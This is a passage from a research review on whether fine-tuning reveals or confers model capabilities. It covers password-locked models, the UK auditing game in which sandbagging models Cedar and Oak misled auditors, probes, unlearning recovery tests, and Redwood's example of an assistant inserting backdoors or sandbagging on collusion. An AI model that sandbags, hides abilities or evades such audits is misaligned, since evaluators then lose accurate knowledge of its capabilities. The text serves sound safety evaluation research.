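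That limit applies to one matrix. Applying rank-1 LoRA throughout an 8-billion-weight Llama model takes about 3 million numbers, according to Morris and colleagues. These could hold 48 million bits, which by the same estimate is 8 million words, or about 27 long textbooks. Venhoff and colleagues cite work in which rank-1 updates recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. A rank-1 update is not necessarily small enough to exclude new knowledge, so this result alone is not strong evidence that the ability already existed.

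The training signal also limits how much information fine-tuning can add. Morris and colleagues point out that in reinforcement learning, the useful information comes from the rewards, and a reward for a right or wrong answer carries at most one bit. Their GSM8K training used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes, so the 90,000 rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. That is far below the 48 million bits a full rank-1 update could store. The argument fails if the model can browse the web during training, because it can then find facts that are not in the rewards and learn to repeat them.

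An update that can hold only a little information can still contain something new and important. An eight-digit access code takes 27 bits, so seven would fit in 208 bits. It may be impossible to make those particular 13 numbers produce a code, but the 208-bit limit doesn't rule it out. The flaw-finding model might lack only the rule that a program must not use memory after releasing it, which takes one short sentence to state.

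The limit does rule out large-scale memorisation. Listing the answers to 1,000 unfamiliar problems, where each answer is a whole number from 1 to 100, would take about 6,600 bits. If a 208-bit change lets a model solve most of those problems, nearly all the information about the answers must come from the problems and the original weights. This is a good reason to think the model already had most of the ability.

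### Measuring the missing information

Vergara-Browne and colleagues turn this idea into a definition. Let $T_\delta$ be the goal of performing task $T$ with a score of at least $\delta$. Its complexity $C(T_\delta)$ is the length of the shortest program that achieves this. If the program may also use a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity is $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$. The information that the model contains about the task is the difference:

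$$I(T_\delta; \theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta).$$

A program that prints the access code needs about 27 bits with or without the model, so the difference is about zero and fine-tuning must have supplied the code. A password-locked model, by contrast, has been trained to hide its skill at finding flaws unless the prompt contains a password. A random 20-character password takes about 131 bits to specify. A program that finds flaws would be very long without the model, but with the model it needs little more than the password. The difference is large, so the model already had the skill. The definition classifies both cases correctly, even though unlocking the skill takes more bits than teaching the code.

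Nobody can compute these quantities in general. Researchers can only find a program that works, which puts an upper limit on $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, but a shorter one may exist. Estimating $C(T_\delta)$ is harder because it requires a short program that does the task without a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore report estimates only for $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$.

To estimate it, they compared programs that adapt a model in different ways. A program could contain a prompt, compressed training examples, or a small set of additional weights. They measured each program's length in bits, including the code needed to use these components but excluding standard software libraries. On GSM8K, a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. Without adaptation, the models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B's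 score for translation into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale.

They also ran the search on copies of Olmo3-7B with random weights. The best program reached 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained model. This control shows that the programs could not do the task without what the model had learned in pretraining.

The required length depends strongly on the target score. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-weight model, performance on GSM8K kept improving until programs reached about 50 billion bits. After the developer's post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. This comparison isn't entirely fair, since the post-training data included GSM8K training problems. Still, an evaluator could find that a few hundred bytes are enough to reach a score of 70%, but that reaching 80% takes gigabytes.

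The length also depends on how the training examples are written. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) trained LoRA updates of many sizes on two Gemma models, using the same problems with different styles of written reasoning. More effective styles needed fewer trained parameters. A large update may therefore mean only that the evaluators chose poor examples.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the bits in the finished program but not the effort needed to find it. Morris and colleagues needed up to 90,000 graded attempts to choose 13 numbers for GSM8K. A limit in bits would therefore be appropriate for judging what the original model contained, but not for judging what an attacker has the resources to do. Someone would also have to choose the limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled combination of length and score that would count as a superficial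 change, and declined to pick one. A limit of 10,000 bits would be as arbitrary as Anthropic's 1%, but it would at least prevent evaluators from teaching the model a whole subject with 150 billion tokens of text.

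## Can training speed and transfer separate revealing from conferring without looking inside?

Evaluators can also look for hidden abilities without examining a model's weights or activations. They can count how many examples the model needs before it succeeds, or check whether training on some questions improves its answers to unrelated ones. They can give the same training to a model that lacks the ability, or ask the original model the same question thousands of times. These tests need only ordinary fine-tuning and scoring, so a mechanistic test is worth the extra work only where it correctly classifies cases that the simpler tests misclassify.

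### How fast a locked ability returns

To find out how reliably fine-tuning reveals abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they know in advance. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used models of about seven billion weights that each did about as well as a much weaker model unless given a password. They fine-tuned the models without using the password, then compared the resulting scores with the scores the models got when given the password.

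The main tasks were writing code, solving competition math problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written answer gives the model more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

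The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, ended up better than Llama-7B but worse than they were with the password, however many answers they saw. Even with good demonstrations, the model's explanations of faulty code fell short, probably because it could not imitate the demonstrations closely. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for weapons and hacking abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A low score after such training is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

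The result with Llama-7B's answers is also a clue to where an improvement came from, because a model that becomes better than its training examples probably did not get the difference from them. The researchers also trained the locked model on answers from the weak model it was already imitating, and scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

Reinforcement learning was less reliable. It restored most of the ability to write and criticise code but did poorly on the math problems, where the locked model rarely produced a right answer to reward. It failed completely when the model produced random text without the password. One of the methods used 32,000 graded answers, so a generous effort limit would not have prevented this failure.

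These models had learned to hide their abilities late in training, which might make the hiding unusually easy to undo. To check this, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained very small models (18 million weights) that were locked from the beginning. These needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. Real hidden abilities could be harder still to reveal. The researchers acknowledge that the larger models had received special training in most of the tasks, which may have made the right behaviour easy to bring back.

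### What a count of examples leaves out

Every locked model in the study already had the ability, so the experiments measure how often fine-tuning fails to reveal a hidden ability, but not how often a fast improvement comes from a new one. To interpret success after four examples, an evaluator needs to know how many examples a model without the ability would have needed. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) makes this objection to measures of relearning time, and adds that some safeguards deliberately slow fine-tuning, which would make a hidden ability look like a missing one.

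*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* explains why training speed is ambiguous even in theory. Suppose the flaw-finding model knows 16 sensible ways to respond to a program, such as summarising it, correcting it or giving the line number of a flaw. One well-chosen example can rule out the other 15, and the model then improves greatly even though it learned only which of its existing skills to use. But one example is also enough to teach the model an access code, which is new information.

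The paper's proposed measure uses the whole course of training instead of a single count. For $n$ training examples, the excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) \; - \; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*).$$

Here $\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i)$ is the model's log loss on the $i$-th answer just before it trains on that answer, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average log loss on new examples, both in bits. The formula adds up the model's loss on each example when first seen, then subtracts what the total would have been if the model had been as good as the finished version all along. The difference estimates how much generally useful information the model took from the data.

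Suppose two models start with a surprise of 5 bits per answer and end with 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. One drops to 0.5 bits after the first ten examples, so its EDL is $10 \times 5 + 990 \times 0.5 - 500 = 45$ bits. The other improves steadily, averaging 2.75 bits, so its EDL is $2{,}750 - 500 = 2{,}250$ bits. An evaluator who compared only the scores before and after training would see no difference.

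The measure also excludes plain memorisation. If the training answers are random, a model may memorise them all, but it will do no better on new examples, and the expected EDL is zero.

Teaching a model a skill with many parts should affect training differently from revealing a skill it already has. If there are 20 equally common kinds of flaw and a model knows none of them, it needs about 72 random examples on average to see every kind. The theory predicts that each example contributes increasing amounts of information as the model gets close to having seen every kind, and less afterwards. Learning the answer format also produces an early burst of information, so the paper recommends scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

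*Bits That Count* (2026) reports that elicitation and teaching have distinct EDL signatures in language models, and that a few bits from one example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of a performance gap. However, EDL also changes with the training method and its settings.

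How the examples present the task also matters. In an informal experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was fine-tuned on 256 tweets labeled as positive or negative in sentiment. The model can classify sentiment when asked, but the prompt told it only to evaluate the text. Four versions of the data used different labels: 1 and 0, the same digits reversed, "Positive" and "Negative", or the arbitrary words "Horizontal" and "Vertical".

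All four tuned models also worked on French translations. When a new prompt asked for the opposite of the model's evaluation, only the models tuned on ordinary labels (1 for positive, or the word itself) ever succeeded. An evaluator who chose an odd label would have revealed a narrower ability with the same number of examples.

### The UK's auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute tested both behavioural and internal methods in a contest, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models for the final game, and another team of three or four auditors tried to find out which were sandbagging. Two models, Cedar and Oak, did worse than they could on some tests, and the other three were honest. Some models, including honest ones, also had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors.

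The tests covered reasoning, programming, hacking challenges, graduate-level science questions and tic-tac-toe. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. In the second, they had 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. A classification counted as correct if the auditors assigned at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to a sandbagger, or at most 50% to an honest model.

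| Model | Truth | Probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Probability of sandbagging, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first, they wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. The scoring rule rewarded confidence, which may partly explain the extreme probabilities. In an easier trial game with five other models and 40 person-hours, the auditors had caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused no honest model.

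Prompting misled the auditors most. Cedar improved less with special prompts than some honest models did, and honest models sometimes improved after irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses. Reading transcripts also misled them. Yew performed like their small reference model but appeared to be much larger, so they mistook its ordinary errors for deliberate ones.

The probes did better. The auditors had trained them on activations recorded while a model played an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were high on many tests, and higher than its scores when the password unlocked it. But double negatives and repeated answer options also set off the probes, causing false alarms on Baobab. Maple looked suspicious until the auditors calibrated its probe on a larger set of ordinary conversations. Oak's probe failed a validation check, so the auditors set it aside. Cedar's high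 scores were correct, but the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on those scores.

Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration was the most effective method. For each test, the auditors took a stronger model's solution to one problem, trained the model they were auditing on it repeatedly, and kept the highest-scoring version. Cedar recovered its full performance on the tests where it had been sandbagging. The auditors ran out of time to try this on the hacking challenges. Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, and Oak improved by about 35 percentage points.

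Oak's result complicates using the test to separate revealing from conferring. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, so roughly 22 points of the gain from the demonstration were not due to undoing the sandbagging. The demonstration may have revealed further ability that the password did not, or it may have taught Oak something about this kind of challenge.

Honest models improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on the science questions, which helped convince the auditors that it was a sandbagger. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% after one demonstration. Their opponent always responded to the same moves in the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. The demonstration clearly conferred this success, although the model learned only one winning sequence and may have been no better at the game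 in general.

Improvements in honest models are not a problem for an evaluator who only wants to know how well a model can perform. Under METR's categories, a failure that one demonstration fixes would count as spurious, whatever its cause. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training in the short term to remove sandbagging, which they conclude may be easier than detecting it. But the method requires a correct demonstration, which may not exist for open-ended research or tasks beyond human ability.

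Other kinds of training were less useful, because transfer between tests could not identify a sandbagger by itself. Training Cedar on a science question raised its hacking score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tests did not raise its hacking score, because Oak sandbagged only on hacking. The honest reference model showed transfer too. A programming demonstration raised its reasoning score by 10 points, as much as a reasoning demonstration did.

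Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not restore any hidden performance either. Similar training had worked in *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025), which compared elicitation methods on password-locked models. Taylor and colleagues note that earlier studies often used training data much closer to the tests.

After the game, the researchers tried more internal methods. They added random noise to the weights, which can disrupt sandbagging and raise the score. The best score with noise averaged 1.09 times the normal score where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times where it was not. They also used sparse autoencoders, which resemble crosscoders but describe one model's activations. The autoencoders found features for errors and hedging in the sandbaggers. But the original Llama model's most active feature during the tests concerned refusing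 unethical requests, even though the model had not refused anything, so this method could also have produced a false alarm.

Internal evidence was therefore less useful than training on a single example in this contest. The result comes from one team of auditors and ten models, including those in the trial round, and both sandbaggers in the final round were built from the same original model. Only the probes were tested fairly under time pressure, because the researchers tried the other internal methods when they already knew the answers.

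### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger offer a cleaner way to separate revealing from teaching, at least for factual knowledge. They studied unlearning, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. An evaluator who retrains such a model on the removed facts can't tell whether it has remembered them or relearned them. Deeb and Roger therefore split the facts into two groups, retrained the model on one, and tested it only on the other.

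The method works only if the facts are independent, so that learning some does not help with guessing the rest. Suppose a developer suspects that a model has memorised 1,000 random access codes and is withholding them. The developer trains it to recite 800 of the codes and then asks for the other 200. If the model gets these right, the training must have made it more likely to state codes it had already memorised, because it cannot have taught the model those 200.

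Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, with facts such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They applied three unlearning methods, retrained on 628 facts and tested on 157 others in multiple-choice form. Their measure was

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the same facts after the same retraining}}.$$

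When unlearning did little damage to the model's other knowledge, the recovery rate for facts from pretraining was at least 88% with every method, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the facts. Retraining the original model as well makes the comparison fair, because any general improvement in answering multiple-choice questions then raises both models' accuracy.

They also needed to show that the retraining didn't teach the held-out facts. To test this, they invented people with random birth years and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its best accuracy on the held-out birthdays was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. Some of that small excess could come from chance, because the researchers reported the best of several training settings.

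When researchers first taught a model the birthdays by fine-tuning and then applied unlearning, the recovery rate fell below 35% for two of the three methods. Knowledge from a brief fine-tuning run may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. A model that learned its dangerous facts this way would be a poor test case for methods meant to work on pretraining knowledge.

A model could also hide individual facts without a general tendency to hide information. To test this, Deeb and Roger trained a model to give wrong birth years for some invented people and right ones for others, while keeping the information in its early layers. Accuracy on the hidden birth years was 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. But they expect this method to fail if a model hides each fact in a different part of the network.

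The test has a more basic limit for dangerous capabilities, because most skills do not divide into independent facts. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example. If evaluators train the flaw-finding model on one kind of flaw and it improves on another, it may have been hiding its skill or may have learned to read code more carefully. The transfer in Cedar and in the honest reference model was ambiguous in the same way. A circuit comparison could in principle help, since it doesn't require the skill to have independent parts.

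### A model that never had the knowledge

Another approach is to give the same fine-tuning to a control model that never had the ability. Suppose training raises the flaw-finding model's score from 5% to 75% and the control's from 5% to 20%. Training alone can apparently add about 15 points, which suggests that the other 55 points of the flaw-finding model's gain came from something it already had.

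Such a control is hard to obtain, because training data drawn from much of the internet usually includes something on every subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built one for biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of pretraining. The resulting models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about potentially dangerous biology.

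The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on scientific papers about the removed subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. According to O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning consistently undoes such safeguards within several hundred steps.

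The filtered models provide a baseline that a simple count of examples lacks. If another model of this size regains its biology knowledge after 300 steps, while the filtered models still resist learning it after 10,000, the training probably revealed knowledge the model already had. The baseline applies only to similar models, data and training settings, and it may not hold for skills such as planning an experiment.

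O'Brien and colleagues made an even more convincing comparison by fine-tuning the models on Wikipedia articles, which had no special connection to biology. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects did not change, so the articles had not taught them the answers. But the same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics, so the models with this safeguard must still have had the knowledge.

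The experiment also tested resistance to only 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the original training data. Anthropic's old 1% limit, if applied to compute, would have allowed about 18 times as much. Each run took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The experiment does not show what a group with $1 million could teach a filtered model.

Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a control has learned. On the biology benchmark the researchers used, always picking the longest answer would get 46% right, compared with 25% for guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives. One attack that altered activations raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores but not their scores when the alternatives were hidden,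 so the models had probably become better at taking multiple-choice tests.

The comparison assumes that the control would learn as fast as the suspect model if neither knew the answers, which may be false. Filtering dangerous biology out of the control's training data also removes some harmless science around it, and the suspect model may learn the answers faster because it knows that science. The evaluator would then mistake easier learning for hidden knowledge. Using a smaller or older model as the control has the same problem.

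The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, but the developer must pretrain a second model, as with controls for probes. If pretraining costs a company $1 billion, a control of the same size would cost about another $1 billion, and each dangerous subject might need its own control. Smaller models could show roughly how learning speed changes with size, but evaluators would then have to extrapolate to the model they want to test.

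Even a perfect control for knowledge does not show what a model can do with help. The filtered models lacked the facts, but they answered well when O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A malicious user might therefore need only such a model and a search tool.

### Sampling the original model many times

Evaluators can also look for an ability before any fine-tuning by letting the original model try many times. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

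$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@1 of 0.1% and a pass@1,000 of 63%. In practice, researchers generate $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn at random from the $n$ are all wrong. With 3 correct answers in 1,000, pass@100 is about 27%.

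This measure is central to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as $k$ grew.

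For example, suppose an original model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them 90% of the time and never solves the other four. Its average score with one attempt rises from 5% to 54%. But with 100 attempts per problem, the original model has an over 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still solves only six of the ten.

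Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. They found that training on a stronger model's solutions can add new solutions, which agrees with the contrast in the steering-vector experiments. If they are right, an evaluator could treat most gains from reinforcement learning as revealed rather than conferred.

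Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. They argue that earlier studies stopped training too soon and relied too much on mathematics, which the original models had already practised heavily.

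Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) questioned the measure because a model can reach the right number through bad reasoning, and with hundreds of attempts it often will. They counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this standard, models trained with reinforcement learning kept an advantage at large $k$.

Lucky guesses can raise pass@k more than one might expect. If every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a program that guesses at random has a pass@1,000 of 63%. In the flaw-finding task, picking lines at random in a 100-line program finds the flaw at least once in 500 attempts more than 99% of the time. Pass@k is much more informative for tasks where guessing almost never works, such as writing a program that exploits the flaw.

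Li and Liu's 2026 framework, in which the outputs a model can practically reach depend on the computing budget, is compatible with both Yue's and Liu's results. It also means that whether reinforcement learning appears to have created an ability may depend on how many times researchers sample the original model. If that model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, researchers who sample it 1,000 times will usually miss the ability and credit it to reinforcement learning, while those who sample it a million times will almost certainly find it.

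No number of failures can show that an ability is absent. After 1,000 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, and after 10,000 it could be 0.03%. Testing 200 programs 10,000 times each would take two million attempts, and reinforcement learning could still amplify a success rate too low for the test to detect.

Repeated sampling is least useful for the models that evaluators worry about most. A model that always refuses will keep refusing no matter how many samples evaluators draw, and a model reliably locked into imitating a weaker one will keep giving the weaker model's answers. In both cases the model has the ability, but pass@k stays low until someone finds the right prompt or fine-tunes the model. A long run of failures is therefore weak evidence that the original model lacked the ability, although a correct answer too complex to guess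 is good evidence that it had it.

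## Does it matter for risk whether fine-tuning revealed or conferred a capability?

Someone who steals a model's weights, or downloads published weights, can fine-tune the model as much as they can afford. They care about what the model will do for them afterwards and how much the fine-tuning will cost. Whether the training brought out an existing circuit or built a new one makes no difference to them or their victims. This is the best argument against mechanistic criteria, and it is correct for one large class of risks, those posed by people who have the weights.

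### The argument from cost

Suppose models A and B both fail to find security flaws, and $5,000 of fine-tuning raises either one's score to 75%. The training activates a mechanism that A already had from pretraining, but creates a new one in B. Under a mechanistic test, only A would count as having the capability, yet a criminal group with $5,000 could get the same ability to find flaws from either model. A developer that published B's weights because of the test would be making a mistake.

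The test can also be too strict. If model C has the skill but outsiders would have to spend $50 million to bring it out, a perfect mechanistic test would count the skill even though the same group can't use it.

This argument can meet the trivialization objection, that enough training can install almost any ability, because an attacker's budget limits the amount of training. If $5,000 would also teach the skill to a model that anyone can already download, publishing B adds little danger. But if bringing the best available alternative to the same score would cost $400,000, B saves an attacker $395,000. Evaluators can estimate both costs by fine-tuning and scoring both models. The savings will probably be larger for abilities from pretraining, since the alternative model may lack them, but evaluators can measure this difference without examining circuits.

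Harding and Sharadin make a related distinction between what a model can do and what people can do with it. Misuse evaluations are about the latter. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create it by itself.

### What people can do and what the model might do

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, separates two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could achieve by modifying the model or working with it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation puts an upper limit on what the model itself might do if something in deployment unlocks dangerous behaviour. Both kinds involve fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, and many evaluations combine the two kinds.

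Judging human-bounding elicitation mostly means comparing the evaluators with the people who might misuse the model. Redwood's example is a red team (people who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might try to use the model and each be more skilled. If the contractors can't get dangerous help from it, the terrorists presumably can't either. This comparison depends on labour, skill and money, all of which can be specified in an effort limit.

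Generalization-bounding elicitation tests a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the model itself. Suppose a developer worries that its coding assistant might insert backdoors into the company's software. The developer fine-tunes a copy to do this as well as possible and counts how many backdoors get past the reviewers. The result shows what the deployed assistant could do if the training only stopped the copy from holding back, but it overstates the danger if the training taught the copy how to hide backdoors, because the deployed assistant doesn't have that skill.

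Redwood gives the extreme example that even GPT-2 could probably learn to misbehave whenever the year 2024 appears in its prompt. Training it to do this would give a developer no evidence about whether the original GPT-2 was likely to evade a safety test.

One solution is to train and test on different tasks, as Deeb and Roger did with facts. But Redwood points out that a model might hold back only on the test tasks. Suppose a developer trains a model on five dangerous tasks and tests it on five others, including colluding with another AI. A model that sandbags only on collusion will do its best on all five training tasks, so training never corrects the sandbagging, and a low score on collusion is only weak evidence that the model can't collude.

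The developer therefore has to choose between training on collusion, which may teach it, and omitting it from training, which may leave an existing skill hidden. A reliable mechanistic test would remove this dilemma, because the developer could train on collusion directly and then check whether the training had reused an existing skill. This is probably the most valuable use of such a test.

Without internal evidence, the developer can still look at how quickly the score rises. Redwood expects fine-tuning to remove sandbagging with few examples, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule like "do not refuse", but it gives two reasons this could fail. Rare sandbagging hardly affects the training loss, so training may leave it in place. A future model might also learn from a month of deployment in ways no practical training run could reproduce. In both cases, the evaluator sees too little improvement,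 or none, for a comparison of circuits before and after training to explain.

### Models that users cannot fine-tune

Many developers offer a model only through a website or an API, so users can write prompts and build software around it but can't change its weights. An ability that fine-tuning had to build is mostly out of these users' reach, but one that fine-tuning only revealed might appear as soon as someone finds the right prompt, as happened with the bomb instructions in Morse code.

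Harding and Sharadin would describe this as the difference between a generic ability and a deployment-specific one. Evaluators decide whether a model has the deployment-specific ability by holding fixed everything that users can't change. A perfect filter on the model's output would remove its deployment-specific ability to write malware. The model would still have the generic ability, and anyone who stole the weights would get the model without the filter.

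For a model served in this way, evidence that fine-tuning conferred a skill is somewhat reassuring but not conclusive, because users can sometimes put the missing knowledge in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered biology models. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can train the model much as someone who stole its weights could, except that the developer can watch what they do.

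### How cheap elicitation will become

An evaluator can measure only how hard it is to elicit a capability with current methods. Redwood notes that better post-training or scaffolding could make published models much more dangerous over time. A developer can hire a red team to stand in for terrorists, but not for the whole machine learning research community. If the developer keeps the weights on secure servers, it can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and restrict the model if necessary. It can't take back published weights, so before publishing them it has to forecast what better methods could elicit.

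Knowing where a skill came from may help with the forecast. Suppose it costs $200,000 to get the same skill from each of two models. The first already succeeds once in a million attempts, and most of the money pays for generating attempts until some succeed and reinforcement learning can reward them. The second lacks knowledge of the subject, and the money pays specialists for 2,000 demonstrations at $100 each.

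A single published prompt could remove almost all the effort of eliciting the capability from the model that sometimes succeeds, much as the word "To" replaced most of a trained vector in the experiments by Sinii and colleagues. The model that doesn't know the subject needs the missing information from an outside source. Supplying it could also become much easier if someone posts the demonstrations online or a stronger model can write them, but a clever prompt alone would not be enough.

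This reasoning is plausible but needs testing. Researchers could take abilities that once required a lot of resources to elicit from several older open models, use mechanistic tests to classify each as coming from pretraining or fine-tuning, and check whether the resources required fell faster for those from pretraining.

### Where the two verdicts conflict

The table combines the cost of training with what it did inside the model. It assumes an effort limit of $1 million and a mechanistic test that is always right. "Counts" means the evaluator treats the original model as having the dangerous ability.

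| | Training reused old machinery | Training built new machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap training | A model trained to refuse finds security flaws again after one demonstration. Effort limit: counts. Mechanistic test: counts. | A model learns to track released memory, which it could not do before, from 1,000 examples costing $5,000. Effort limit: counts. Mechanistic test: does not count. |
| Costly training | A model hides its skill unless the prompt contains a password. Nobody can write good demonstrations, and reinforcement learning would cost $20 million. Effort limit: does not count. Mechanistic test: counts. | A model trained without any biology learns to plan experiments from $20 million of new laboratory data. Effort limit: does not count. Mechanistic test: does not count. |

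For the model that learns to track memory for $5,000, the right criterion depends on the threat. If its weights are public or might be stolen, the effort limit is right, because almost any attacker can afford the training. If the concern is that the model might attack its developer's systems unprompted, the mechanistic test is right, because only the evaluators' fine-tuned copy can track memory, and that copy isn't the model being deployed. But the developer's next round of training could easily include 1,000 similar examples, so the evaluators should repeat the test for each new version.

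For the password-locked model, the effort limit correctly excludes the skill when the threat is a thief with $1 million, who can't afford to bring it out. But the model already has the skill, and could use it immediately if the password appeared in a document it read while deployed. An evaluation of what the deployed model might do should therefore count the skill. A decision about publishing the weights should count it too, because the cost of bringing it out could fall from $20 million to $20,000 within a few years.

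In the password-locked case, an evaluator who stops at $1 million never sees the model succeed, so they have no successful tuned model whose circuit they could compare with the original's. They could find signs of the capability only by testing the original model, for example by training a probe to detect flaws from its activations or by looking for an easier version of the task that the model can already do.

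For misuse by people who can change the weights, a fine-tuning limit based on attackers' resources is therefore appropriate. A mechanistic test is better suited to assessing what a deployed model might do unprompted. If users can only prompt the model, evaluators need a limit on prompting and scaffolding effort, and signs that fine-tuning reused existing mechanisms are a reason to search harder for a prompt that elicits the capability.

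### New combinations of old skills

A model may be able to do every step of a dangerous task but not the whole task. A model that learns to combine the steps, like the one Wang and colleagues trained on two-step arithmetic, does not fit clearly anywhere in the table. Several groups have since studied how reinforcement learning produces such combinations.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a set of 25 small functions that change a string of letters, for example by deleting repeated letters. The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so the model could not guess what they did. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on some of the functions and tested the model on combinations of the others.

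Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on combinations of two and near zero on combinations of three. If chaining functions caused no extra errors, accuracy would be about $0.9^2 = 81\%$ on two functions and $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ on three. Some of the shortfall could arise because the intermediate strings are harder to work with, but most of it suggests that the model could not chain functions reliably, even though it knew each one.

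Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions worked much better. Accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on combinations of three and from 1% to 15% on combinations of four, although the model had not trained on any that long. Supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same two-function problems improved accuracy on longer ones only a little. The ability also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that could do the basic steps of Countdown, but had never trained on combining them, reached 35% on harder puzzles.

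Yuan and colleagues call this a new skill, which they define as a reasoning strategy that lets a model solve previously unsolvable problems by systematically combining what it can already do. A mechanistic test that looked only for components that existed before fine-tuning would probably classify the skill as revealed.

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found a different result with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task was arithmetic with scrambled symbols for numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a calculation, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version of the model had seen examples that chained two problems, and the other had seen only separate problems. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems greatly improved the version that had seen chains. The other version had the individual skills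 but did not improve at all.

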